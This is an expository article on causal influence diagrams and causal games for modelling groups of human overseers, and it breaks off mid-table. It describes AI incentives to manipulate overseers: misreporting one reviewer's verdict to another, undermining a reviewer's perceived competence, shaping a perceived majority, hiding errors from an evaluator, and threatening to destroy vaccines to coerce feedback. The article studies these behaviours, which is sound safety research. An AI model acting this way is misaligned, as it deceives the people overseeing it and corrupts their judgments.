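# Representing groups of human overseers in causal influence diagrams

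## Influence diagrams and the single human overseer

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what a decision-maker can choose, what it knows when it chooses, what it is trying to maximise, and which parts of the world affect which others. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems. It shows how to identify which variables a system would benefit from influencing, and which it would benefit from responding to, given the system's objective and the causal structure of its surroundings.

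An overseer is a person whose judgment of an AI system's output affects what the system gets or is allowed to do. For example, developers train many AI systems on people's ratings, and companies let people decide what a system may do next. If the reward depends on an overseer's judgment, the system may gain by influencing that judgment, honestly or otherwise, and an influence diagram shows how. Diagrams of oversight usually contain one human, but in practice there are often several, who confer with each other and sometimes learn of each other's views through the AI itself. Without some definitions, it is hard to say whether one node can represent them all.

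### Nodes, arrows and policies

A CID is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every arrow has a direction and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Chance nodes (usually drawn as circles) represent facts about the world, decision nodes (squares) represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes (diamonds) represent the quantities whose sum the agent maximises. Arrows into chance and utility nodes represent causal effects, while arrows into decision nodes, called information links, show what the agent observes before choosing.

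*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a fitness app as an example. The app recommends a calorie intake (the decision) to make the user as fit as possible (the utility). The best intake depends on the user's physical activity (a chance node), which the app cannot measure, so it relies on a step count from a tracker. Arrows run from activity to step count, from activity to fitness and from intake to fitness, and an information link runs from step count to intake.

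A policy specifies the agent's choice, or the probabilities of its choices, for everything it might observe. If the diagram has only one decision, the policy is a single decision rule.

The graph shows only which variables can affect which others. To calculate anything, one also needs functions, which Everitt and colleagues add in their 2021 paper with a structural causal influence model (SCIM), written $\langle G, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$. $G$ is the diagram. $\mathcal{E}$ contains one background variable per node, representing whatever the modeller left out. $F$ gives every node except the decision a function that computes its value from its parents and its background variable. $P$ is a probability distribution under which the background variables are independent of each other. In the fitness app, the step count might equal the steps really taken plus an error, which is the background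 variable.

The decision node has no function until the agent picks a policy $\pi$. Then every variable has a function, and one can compute an intervention by forcing a variable to some value, ignoring the arrows into it, and working out the rest. A policy is optimal if it maximises the expected total utility, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$. All the randomness sits in the background variables because the definition of an incentive relies on a counterfactual, a question about how the same case would have gone had one thing been different. Such a question has a definite answer only if the background variables keep their values.

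### The one-overseer diagram

The usual picture of oversight needs four nodes.

| Node | Kind | Arrows in from | Stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | chance | none | the task and the facts about it |
| D | decision | T (information link) | the AI's output |
| J | chance | T and D | the overseer's judgment of the output |
| U | utility | J | the AI's reward |

The basic diagram is D → J → U, where D is the AI's output, J is the human's judgment and U is the reward. It simplifies the structure that several published diagrams share, and does not exactly match any of them. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew diagrams of the main proposals of the time for training very capable AI safely. Any human judgment in these diagrams comes from one person. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a user picks the winner,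 so a single node for the user's judgment determines both rewards. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, place one evaluator between the AI's answer and its reward. They also note that modellers often leave the developers implicit, although developers are agents with limited information too.

No arrow runs from T to U, so the facts affect the reward only through the overseer's judgment of them. Friedl and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a training objective cannot depend directly on anything the developers do not observe.

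J is a chance node, so the overseer is modelled as a function from what she sees to a verdict, with no aims of her own. The diagram therefore has only one decision. As the tutorial *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains, an influence diagram covers a single agent's choices, and strategic interaction needs the multi-agent version.

The arrows must also represent real causal relationships. If the output fully determines the judgment, a modeller could replace J → U with D → U and get the same probabilities under every policy. But the judgment would no longer lie between output and reward, so the diagram would no longer show any incentive to influence it. Everitt and colleagues demonstrate the problem in an appendix to *Agent Incentives* with two abstract diagrams that give the same probabilities, though only the one with the true causal arrow shows the incentives correctly.

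### The instrumental control incentive

According to the 2019 paper with the fitness app, an agent has an incentive to control any variable that it could profit from setting at will. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that this definition is too broad. Under it, a chess program would have an incentive to control its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring the resignation about. They wanted a concept limited to variables that the agent's decision can influence.

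*Agent Incentives* gives the standard example, a recommender that chooses posts for a user and earns clicks. The posts (D) affect the user's opinions (O), and both affect clicks (U). Suppose political posts leave the user agitated, apolitical posts leave the user calm, and the chance of a click has the following invented values.

| | Agitated user | Calm user |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 0.8 | 0.4 |
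| Apolitical posts | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The chance of a click is 0.8 for political posts and 0.5 for apolitical posts, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. If the user still saw political posts but had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, the chance of a click would drop to 0.4. This is the nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$, the clicks that would result if only the user's opinions responded to a different decision $d$, here showing apolitical posts. Because it differs from 0.8, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The nested counterfactual isolates the effect that runs through opinion, whereas the 0.5 from switching to apolitical posts also reflects the different appeal of the posts themselves.

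In general, an agent that has observed $o$ has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, under every optimal policy $\pi$, the expected gap between the actual utility and the nested counterfactual is not zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o\,] \neq 0.$$

The 2021 wording does not specify which $d$ it means; Carey and colleagues clarify that some alternative decision must make the difference. Statisticians call this quantity a natural indirect effect, here the effect of $D$ on utility through $X$. Side effects alone do not create the incentive. If every optimal policy agitates the user but agitation does not affect clicks, there is no incentive on agitation. The formula requires a difference in utility, not a loss, so an agent can have the incentive on a variable that its best available decision pushes the wrong way.

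### The path criterion

Modellers rarely know the functions, so a test that needs only the graph is useful. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a CID with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, D ⇢ X ⇢ U. "Admits" means that at least one SCIM with this graph contains the incentive.

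The "only if" half is the soundness claim that, without a path, no choice of functions can create the incentive. Either the decision cannot reach $X$, so $X$ has the same value whatever the agent does, or $X$ cannot reach any utility node, so changing $X$ does not affect the utility. In both cases, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ equals $\mathcal{U}$.

The proof of the "if" half, completeness, constructs a model with the incentive. In this model, each variable on the path after the decision copies the one before it, and all other variables are zero. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the utility equals that choice. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ alone had responded as though the choice were 0, the utility would have been 0. These utilities differ, so the model has the incentive.

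For the recommender, the test identifies the clicks and the influenced opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the decision cannot affect them. Rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of what the original user would have liked could break the path through the influenced opinions. The recommender would still have an incentive to increase predicted clicks, and so would still deliver content that the user wants. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it, since pursuing the proxy can lead to the same decisions.

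In the one-overseer diagram, D → J → U is a path of the required form, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's judgment. The computer scientist Stuart Russell hypothesised that an advanced AI would manipulate its human overseer for reward, and Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

Meeting the path criterion does not show that an AI is manipulating its overseer, because an AI that earns approval by doing good work influences the overseer's judgment along the same path as one that earns it by deceit. Approval that did not respond to the AI's output would be useless for training. Distinguishing the two cases requires a definition of manipulation, which the path criterion does not contain.

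Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied the criterion to a real training method. Their system optimises only its immediate reward, and part of that reward is the approval of an overseer who estimates how useful the action will be later on. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives on the states and rewards of all later steps; under their method, only those of the current step remain. The approval is among them. They concede that the AI still has an incentive to manipulate its source, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. (Their informal gloss, that an agent has an incentive to control whatever it could profit from controlling directly, is closer to the generous 2019 notion than to the definition they cite.)

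### Response incentives and d-separation

A variable can also carry a response incentive, which means that under every optimal policy, some change in the variable would change the decision. Designers may want this, as when a system should react to its shutdown button, but it can also be a warning sign, as when a university's grade predictor has an incentive to react to an applicant's race.

The graphical test for response incentives uses d-separation, a rule for telling from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another once certain others are known. We can illustrate this by adding one more observation to the fitness app example, an estimate of the distance walked, which the tracker computes from the step count alone.

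distance ← steps ← activity → fitness ← intake

Information can travel along such a path in either direction, and each node in the middle either lets it through or blocks it. At steps, the arrows form a chain (activity → steps → distance). A chain is open until somebody observes the middle node. Once the app has the step count, the distance estimate adds nothing about activity. At activity, the arrows form a fork (steps ← activity → fitness), which is also open until somebody observes the middle node, so steps are informative about fitness. At fitness, the arrows form a collider (activity → fitness ← intake), which is blocked until somebody observes the middle node or one of its effects. For example, if a user ate as advised and is still unfit, she has probably not been moving much. Two variables are d-separated, given what has been observed, if every path between them is blocked at one or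 more nodes.

An observation can be useful exactly when it is still connected to a utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and all other observations. The step count is connected to such a node through physical activity, but the distance estimate is not, because the known step count and the known decision block every path from it. An optimal policy can ignore the estimate, so its information link is deleted. After all such links are deleted, the diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path still runs from $X$ to the decision. The app can therefore have a response incentive on physical activity, which it never observes directly, but not on the distance estimate.

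In the one-overseer diagram, the task facts T connect to the reward through the judgment J, so the AI may have reason to let the facts shape its output. Deleting T → J leaves the overseer to judge the output without access to the facts. T is then d-separated from U given D, so some optimal policy ignores the facts and, by the same published criterion, the AI has no response incentive on them.

### Possible incentives and actual ones

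A path shows that an incentive is possible for some choice of functions, not that it exists. If the recommender's political posts earned 0.8 and its apolitical posts 0.5 whatever the user's mood, the incentive on opinion would disappear, even though the graph could keep its path through opinion. The same is true of an overseer who approves everything she sees. Only a missing arrow rules out an effect, so negative results are stronger than positive ones, and leaving an arrow out is a stronger modelling assumption than including it.

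Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that graphs can overestimate incentives. They were somewhat reassured by Christopher Meek's theorem that almost all probability distributions show the dependences a graph allows, which they thought could likely be adapted to incentives. This reassurance is reasonable for functions that nobody chose, but weaker when people design the functions, as they do when they write rules for reviewers, because a designer may aim for precisely the exceptional case. The criteria also do not measure strength, so a path through a barely attentive overseer looks the same as a path through a gullible one.

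An incentive is also a property of optimal policies, and a trained system is not guaranteed to have an optimal policy. The same 2019 paper says that assuming perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defends the assumption as the limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. In the paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues describe the agent's utility as "a kind of fiction", because a system with frozen parameters may receive no reward at all after training. The diagram then predicts the system's behaviour only if the system acts as though it were still receiving reward.

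Friedl and colleagues show how that can fail even for a very capable system. Suppose an AI labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and its reward depends on a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. The AI can earn full reward either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would say. The two policies give different answers only later, on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce one that imitates the evaluator, even if the evaluator never erred in training. If the evaluator made errors that the AI could learn, every agent that is fully capable by the training objective imitates the evaluator.

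So a modeller can correctly work out the incentive on J from the reward the developers chose and still be wrong about what the finished system pursues. Removing an incentive does not guarantee that the system will avoid the behaviour either. Farquhar and colleagues caution that their method removes the training incentive for multi-step cheating, but that a system might still cheat for reasons it picked up elsewhere.

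## Drawing several overseers as separate nodes

Suppose an AI system has finished a piece of software that two people must review before the company releases it. Reviewer 1 inspects the software and approves or rejects it. The AI reports her judgment to reviewer 2, who has also inspected the software and who decides whether to release it. The AI earns its reward if he releases it. This relay example is close to the smallest case in which one overseer learns of another's view through the AI.

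| Node | Kind | Arrows in from | Stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | chance | none | the quality of the finished software |
| S₁ | chance | Q | what reviewer 1 notices in it |
| S₂ | chance | Q | what reviewer 2 notices in it |
| J₁ | chance | S₁ | reviewer 1's judgment |
| D | decision | J₁ (information link) | what the AI chooses to report |
| M | chance | D | the message that reaches reviewer 2 |
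| B | chance | M | reviewer 2's belief about J₁ |
| J₂ | chance | B and S₂ | reviewer 2's decision on release |
| U | utility | J₂ | the AI's reward |

The signals S₁ and S₂ are private, so neither reviewer knows what the other noticed. M is a separate node because the message that arrives may differ from the one the AI chose, for instance if a ticketing system cuts it short. J₂ is a chance node, even though reviewer 2 makes a decision, because the AI is the only agent in this diagram.

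B is a second-order belief, one about what someone else believes or judges. An example in *Challenges with Partial Observability of Human Evaluators in Reward Learning* (2024) also puts a belief between an AI's output and a person's verdict. An agent installs graphics drivers twice, and something goes wrong both times. The second time, the agent hides the error, so the human evaluator believes that this attempt went better and rewards it. That belief is about the agent's work, whereas B is about a colleague's judgment. B represents what reviewer 2 concludes from the message alone. He might also reason that software that looks bad to him probably looked bad to her, which would add an arrow from S₂ to B but would not change any of the results below.

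No published paper seems to draw several human overseers of one AI system in this way. The criteria come from the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, but their application to the relay example is new.

### Everything human in one node

Merging two reviewers into one node is the simplest way to draw them, but it can create a cycle, which a CID cannot contain. Under the merging rule that Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) give in *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs*, one group of variables has an arrow to another whenever any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second. If S₁, S₂, J₁, B and J₂ are merged into one node H, the rule produces H → D, because the AI observes reviewer 1's judgment, and D → M → H, because the AI writes to reviewer 2. Together, these arrows form the cycle H → D → M → H.

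Yvernes and colleagues extend the usual rules of causal inference to merged graphs with cycles, but the path criterion for incentives assumes a graph without cycles. To use a single human node, a modeller therefore has to delete H → D, so the diagram no longer shows that the AI knows reviewer 1's verdict when it writes its report. The remaining graph is D → M → H → U, with Q → H. By the path criterion, the AI may have an instrumental control incentive on H, so it may gain by influencing "the human". This is true, but it does not specify which human, or which aspect of them, the AI may gain by influencing.

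Merging overseers can also create a path that does not really exist. Suppose the AI talks to an intern whom nobody consults, while a manager who hears from neither of them decides on release. Merging the intern with the manager gives D → H → U, though the AI cannot affect its reward through either person. Merging cannot hide a real path from the decision to the utility, because each arrow on the path either remains an arrow between groups or disappears inside one. So if a merged diagram has no path through the human node, the AI has no control incentive on any of the people inside it.

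There is a similar asymmetry in causal inference. According to *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026), under mild assumptions, if the clustered graph is enough to work out a causal effect from observational data, then so is the original graph. The converse can fail because merging nodes discards information.

Some safety proposals can't be shown in a diagram that merges all the overseers into one node. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggests that one human could interact with an AI while a separate human evaluates its behaviour, because a person the AI has manipulated may not notice the manipulation when giving feedback. If the two people have separate nodes, the diagram has D → user and D → evaluator → U, and the AI has no control incentive on the user unless the user's opinion reaches the evaluator.

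### The same people in separate nodes

In the full relay diagram, one directed path leads from the AI's decision to its reward:

D → M → B → J₂ → U

The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the message, on reviewer 2's belief about reviewer 1, and on the release decision. It admits none on reviewer 1's judgment, J₁, because no directed path runs from D to J₁. In this graph, reviewer 1 judges before the AI reports, so the AI cannot change her judgment, though it may gain by misrepresenting it.

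As with a single overseer, the incentive includes honest influence. If reviewer 1 approved the software, a true report of her approval raises reviewer 2's belief that she approved it, just as a false report would if she had rejected it. A node for whether B matches J₁ would have no arrow to U, so the AI has no incentive to make reviewer 2 wrong as such. Whether a false report increases the AI's expected utility depends on the probabilities and payoffs.

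The diagram also separates what the AI would like to change from what it can change. The AI could benefit from setting the software's quality, since better software makes a better impression on reviewer 2 (Q → S₂ → J₂ → U). Everitt and colleagues would say that Q has value of control. But the software is already finished when the AI writes its report, so the AI has no instrumental control incentive on Q.

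That depends on when the AI acts. Suppose the AI also wrote the summary that reviewer 1 used, so an earlier decision D₀ affects S₁. The path criterion covers only diagrams with one decision, but a modeller can fix the AI's later reporting policy in advance and treat D as a chance node. The path is then D₀ → S₁ → J₁ → D → M → B → J₂ → U, and the AI may have an incentive to influence reviewer 1's judgment.

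The AI may also have a reason to pay attention to what reviewer 1 really decided. Her judgment is connected to the reward by a path that stays open once D is known:

J₁ ← S₁ ← Q → S₂ → J₂ → U

If reviewer 1 rejected the software, it is probably bad, and reviewer 2 has probably noticed. Suppose he orders an audit whenever the AI reports an approval that conflicts with his own evidence, and an audit is worse for the AI than a plain refusal. The AI may then do best to report a rejection truthfully. In the 2021 paper's terms, the diagram admits a response incentive on J₁. If reviewer 2 had no evidence of his own, the path would disappear, and some optimal policy would send the same message whatever reviewer 1 had decided. His evidence could therefore make the AI's report depend on reviewer 1's decision, but the merged diagram cannot show this because it has lost the information link.

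For the same reason, a modeller cannot drop Q to save space. In their 2019 paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues point out that modellers can often leave out a variable, but not if it explains why two others are correlated. Without Q, the reviewers' signals would look independent, so reviewer 1's verdict would appear to contain no information about what reviewer 2 noticed.

### Other nodes and arrows worth drawing

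Reviewer 2 has beliefs about reviewer 1 besides B, and the AI may be able to affect those too. The path criterion applies in the same way to the following nodes, although none of the published diagrams discussed so far contains them.

Competence is probably the most important. Let C be reviewer 2's belief about how reliable reviewer 1 is, with arrows M → C → J₂. An AI that has to pass on reviewer 1's rejection word for word could add that she is new to this kind of software. B would still be accurate, but reviewer 2 would give the rejection less weight. A company that checked only whether reports matched the original verdicts would miss this.

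The AI cannot promote anyone, by contrast, so no arrow runs from D to a reviewer's rank, and the AI has no control incentive on rank. But if reviewer 2 defers to senior colleagues, rank has an arrow to J₂. An AI that knows the ranks may then have a response incentive on them. For example, it might mention a director's approval first and a junior engineer's doubts last.

With three or more reviewers, the last one may also have an impression of what most of the others think. This perceived majority should have its own node, because the AI can change it by choosing whose views to mention, without saying anything false about any one reviewer. The AI gains from this only if the impression affects the last reviewer's judgment.

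A node doesn't have to represent a whole person. Reviewer 2 has three nodes (S₂, B and J₂). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats its human entities as roles, and one person may fill several. The framework also describes oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor a system, intervene, and then monitor the results. An acyclic diagram needs new nodes for each round of the loop.

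### What the extra nodes cost

The number of possible beliefs to represent grows quickly with the number of overseers. Among $n$ overseers, there are $n(n-1)$ possible beliefs about a colleague's judgment. There are $n(n-1)^2$ possible beliefs about what a colleague believes about someone else's judgment, including what the colleague believes about the judgment of the overseer holding the belief.

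| Overseers | Beliefs about a colleague's judgment | Beliefs about a colleague's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 90 | 810 |

The AI might influence any of these beliefs directly. With five overseers, the modeller has to decide whether to draw each of 20 possible arrows from the AI to beliefs of the simpler kind alone, which allows $2^{20}$ different diagrams, or about a million.

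Even the relay diagram contains more assumptions than it seems to. Nine nodes in a fixed order could have up to 36 arrows between them, and this diagram has nine. Each of the 27 missing arrows is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another, and if any of these assumptions is wrong, the analysis may miss an incentive.

The 2019 paper on safety frameworks gives an example of an arrow that modellers wrongly omit. Developers often train a prediction system on the assumption that its answers do not affect the outcomes used to score it. But suppose people trade on a system's stock predictions before the outcome is known. If the system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless, and enough people believe it, the company may go bankrupt, which would earn the system full reward. Something similar could happen in the relay example if reviewer 1 can revise her verdict. If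 reviewer 2 tells her he has heard that she approved, she may decide she was too harsh. The AI's message would then affect her final judgment, and the diagram would need a node for that judgment and a path to it from M.

Everitt and colleagues say that a directed path should run from one variable to another if and only if an intervention on the first could affect the second. A company could test whether it was right to omit some arrows by varying what the AI tells reviewer 2 and checking whether reviewer 1's final verdicts change. If the company drew every conceivable arrow, nearly everything after the AI's decision would lie on a path to the AI's reward, and the diagram would be little more informative than the merged one. Each omitted arrow therefore needs a reason, such as a rule that reviewer 1 submits her verdict before anyone else can contact her.

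### More nodes or more players

An incentive to misinform one overseer about another can appear even in a model with a single agent. The relay diagram has one decision node and one utility node, both belonging to the AI, and it has this incentive on B, the node for what reviewer 2 believes about reviewer 1. Giving that belief its own node was enough for the incentive to appear.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues reached a similar result in a post on proposals for supervising AI, with an AI helper in place of a second human. The helper watches the system in training and advises a human on what feedback to give. When the helper has its own node, the diagram shows that the system has an incentive to deceive it, in addition to the existing incentive to influence the human. Ward and colleagues also worry that the helper and the system might collude, which they can analyse only by treating the helper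 as an agent with goals.

Reviewer 2 in the relay diagram is a chance node, which follows a fixed function, so it trusts a report of approval equally whether the AI is always honest or reports approval every time. A real reviewer would probably grow suspicious after a few bad releases. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects, and notes that humans usually would. So the relay diagram is a reasonable model of one false message in a channel that reviewer 2 has good reason to trust, but a poor model of an AI whose policy is to lie.

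Not every reviewer adapts so readily. One who must follow a fixed checklist is like a thermostat, which is not an agent by the same definition because it would behave the same way if somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for a heater that cools. Similarly, a chance node describes the reviewer well enough from day to day, but over a year her managers may adapt to the AI by rewriting the checklist.

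Ignoring adaptation can also make the path criterion unreliable. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, rather than real ones, seemed to have no incentive to change its users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on how the prediction model is trained. If developers train it on past users' behaviour, a change in how people react to posts changes the predictions, and so what the recommender learns to do. The same diagram fits systems with and without this dependence. They conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only if the functions of the chance and utility nodes do not depend on any other node's function or decision rule. A reviewer who learns from the AI's track record violates this condition, because the function from M to B depends on the AI's decision rule.

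Reviewers also have their own interests. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who label training data and may misreport their views to pull a system towards their own preferences. It shows that existing training methods do not prevent this, and that a single strategic labeller can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with the group's welfare. A chance node can represent any fixed pattern of misreporting, but it does not show why reviewers misreport or how their reports would change under new rules.

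Finally, reviewers respond to one another. Reviewer 1 may be strict because she expects reviewer 2 to be lenient, while he is lenient because he expects her to be strict. An arrow from J₁ to J₂ would show that he reacts to her verdict, but not that each has chosen a general approach with the other's in mind. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) represents this with extra nodes for the agents' decision rules and arrows between them. In the version that Kenton and colleagues use, these arrows may form cycles even though the arrows between events do not.

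The closest published case to several overseers needs to model the humans as players for much the same reason. In an example from *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), two teams, each made up of a human and an AI, produce two types of vaccine. Each human states which type they prefer, and each AI has to learn its goal from what the humans say. One AI can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines in order to change what the other team's human says, and therefore the goal that team's AI learns. The threatened human's best policy is to give in. The threat works only because this human compares the consequences of giving in and refusing. A modeller could set a chance node to "gives in", but the node would have no preferences on which to base that comparison. The paper's diagram is informal, and the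 two humans do not jointly oversee one system, because each is on a team with a different AI.

Adding players can also complicate a diagram without adding much insight, as Everitt and colleagues found in 2019 when they considered treating earlier AI systems in a chain of training as agents. In the relay example, reviewer 1 can stay a chance node as long as she judges the software on its merits and does not care what happens to her verdict. Reviewer 2 needs his own decision node once he can learn how far to trust the AI.

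## Treating overseers as players in a causal game

If reviewer 2 adapts to the AI, the AI's best report depends on how he reads reports, and his best way of reading them depends on how the AI writes them. A causal game can show this, unlike a diagram with one decision node, because it has a separate decision node and utility node for each person who adapts.

### A test for who is a player

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently, which can be tested by experiment. In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes right because the cheese is usually there. The mouse is an agent because it will go left if an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and it has enough trials to notice. A rock that happens to block a pipe may suit its position just as well, but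 it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

For reviewer 2, the experiment would have two steps. First, the company changes the consequences of his decision and tells him so, for example by announcing that an automated check will now catch any serious fault after release. If he starts to release software that he would have refused before, his decision rule has changed. Second, the company stops his decision from having any effect, perhaps by telling him that it will file his verdicts for a month without using them. If the automated check now makes no difference to his verdicts, he was adapting because of the consequences, so he should have a decision node. If the check still makes him more lenient, something other than the consequences explains the change.

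A similar experiment helps identify his utility node. If he responds to the risk of product failures only while failures reduce his bonus, then he values the bonus and cares about failures only because they affect it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this kind recover the correct diagram, but they assume that every agent responds optimally to every change. A reviewer who changes his behaviour is probably a player, but real reviewers skim announcements, so one who doesn't change may be a player who missed the email.

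Most systems trained by reinforcement learning pass this test only when considered together with their training process, because a trained policy does not adapt until developers retrain it. The AI's decision node then represents both the system and its training. A system that could read about a change and immediately adjust its behaviour would pass the test on its own.

### The relay example as a game

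An influence diagram with several players is a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID). Daphne Koller and Brian Milch set out the theory in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003), aiming to represent and solve games efficiently. A MAID has the same three kinds of node as a CID, but each decision node and each utility node belongs to a particular agent. Arrows between the other nodes need only represent statistical dependence.

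In the relay example, Q, S₁, S₂, J₁ and M stay as they were. The decision and utility nodes are now as follows.

| Node | Belongs to | Arrows in from | Stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | the AI | J₁ (information link) | what the AI chooses to report |
| U | the AI | J₂ | the AI's reward |
| J₂ | reviewer 2 | M and S₂ (information links) | the decision on release |
| U₂ | reviewer 2 | Q and J₂ | how good that decision was |

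The game no longer includes node B, which represented reviewer 2's belief about reviewer 1's judgment, because reviewer 2 is now a player who works out what to believe from the message, his own evidence and the AI's decision rule. The same message can therefore lead to different beliefs.

A policy profile, written $\pi$, gives every agent a policy. As Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, explain, a policy profile turns every decision node into a chance node, which fixes the probability of every outcome. Agent $i$'s expected utility is then the expected sum of its own utility nodes, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}^i]$. A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own policy:

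$$\mathbb{E}_{(\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i})}[\,\mathcal{U}^i] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{\pi}^i,\,\pi^{-i})}[\,\mathcal{U}^i] \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \hat{\pi}^i.$$

Here $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents.

The relay game has at least one Nash equilibrium, because each player makes only one decision. A game may have no equilibrium if an agent makes several decisions and forgets the earlier ones. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* gives an example in which an agent makes two choices, loses if they don't match, and faces an opponent who gains by predicting them. The agent needs to be both unpredictable and consistent, so it needs to settle both choices with one coin toss. If it has to toss a separate coin for each, the game has no equilibrium. An AI that wrote to each reviewer in a separate session, with no shared memory, could have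 the same problem.

A causal game is a MAID in which all the arrows are causal, so the model correctly predicts the effects of interventions whichever decision rules the agents adopt. A structural causal game also has background variables, like those in a SCIM, so it can be used to answer counterfactual questions. The relay game is already a causal game if its arrows correctly represent causal relationships.

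### Which decision rules depend on each other

If the AI reports truthfully, Reviewer 2 should give its reports some weight. But the AI would then do better to report approval every time, in which case he should ignore its reports. Each player's best rule therefore depends on the other's rule.

One decision rule is strategically relevant to another if changing the first can change which choice of the second is best. Koller and Milch found a test for this that needs only the graph. To find out whether the rule at decision Y is relevant to the rule at decision X:

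1. Add a node $\Pi_Y$ for the rule at Y, with an arrow into Y.
2. Treat X, and everything the agent observes before choosing X, as known.
3. Look for an open path from $\Pi_Y$ to a utility node that belongs to the agent choosing X and that X can affect.

The rule at Y is relevant for some choice of functions if and only if there is an open path.

To test whether reviewer 2's rule is relevant to the AI's, treat D and J₁ as known. The path is short:

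$\Pi_{J_2}$ → J₂ → U

The AI does not know J₂ when it writes its report, so the path is open. The AI has to consider how reviewer 2 will respond.

In the other direction, the known nodes are J₂, M and S₂, and the path runs backwards through reviewer 1:

$\Pi_D$ → D ← J₁ ← S₁ ← Q → U₂

D is a collider, but reviewer 2 has observed its effect M, which opens the path at D. He has not observed J₁, S₁ or Q, so the rest of the path is open too. Reviewer 2 needs to consider the AI's rule for deciding what to report, because it determines how strongly the message counts as evidence about the software's quality.

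Neither player can therefore settle on a best rule without considering the other's. Hammond and colleagues find the same two-way dependence in a game where a worker decides whether to get a degree and an automated hiring system, which cannot see how hard-working he is, decides whether to hire him. (Their 2021 and 2023 papers draw the arrows between decision rules in opposite directions, so readers who compare them should check which convention applies.)

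Any of three small changes to the relay game makes the dependence one-way. If the AI did not know reviewer 1's judgment, the arrow from J₁ to D would disappear, and the AI's rule would not matter to reviewer 2 because the report would give him no information. The AI's rule would also not matter to him if he saw her judgment himself, since observing J₁ blocks the path, or if he were paid per release and did not care about quality, since no arrow would then run from Q to U₂. In all three cases, reviewer 2's rule can still matter to the AI.

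Making reviewer 1 a player has the opposite effect. Suppose J₁ becomes her decision, and she too wants good software released and bad software stopped. By the same test, each of the three rules is then relevant to both of the others. The least obvious case is that her rule matters to the AI even though the AI knows her verdict. Her rejection is stronger evidence that the software is bad if she is lenient than if she is strict, so the AI needs to know how strict she is to predict what reviewer 2 has noticed.

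A mechanised graph puts these dependences into the diagram by adding one node for each decision rule and one for the function of each chance or utility node. A decision rule has an arrow from each added node that is relevant to it. With reviewer 1 as a chance node again, the relay game gets nine extra nodes. The AI's rule and reviewer 2's rule each have an arrow from every other extra node except the one for the other player's utility. The AI doesn't need to know reviewer 2's utility once it knows how he responds to messages.

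### Changes that players know about and changes they don't

In a game, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the players knew about it when they chose their policies. If they knew, the intervention is pre-policy and they can adapt to it. Otherwise it is post-policy, and their policies stay the same. In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention changes one of the extra nodes, so its effects can spread to the decision rules, whereas a post-policy intervention changes an ordinary node and leaves every decision rule unchanged.

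*Reasoning about Causality in Games* works through the hiring example with numbers. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and a degree subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. The game has three kinds of equilibrium.

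| The worker | The hiring system | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| never gets a degree | hires anyone without a degree and may treat graduates in any way | 5 |
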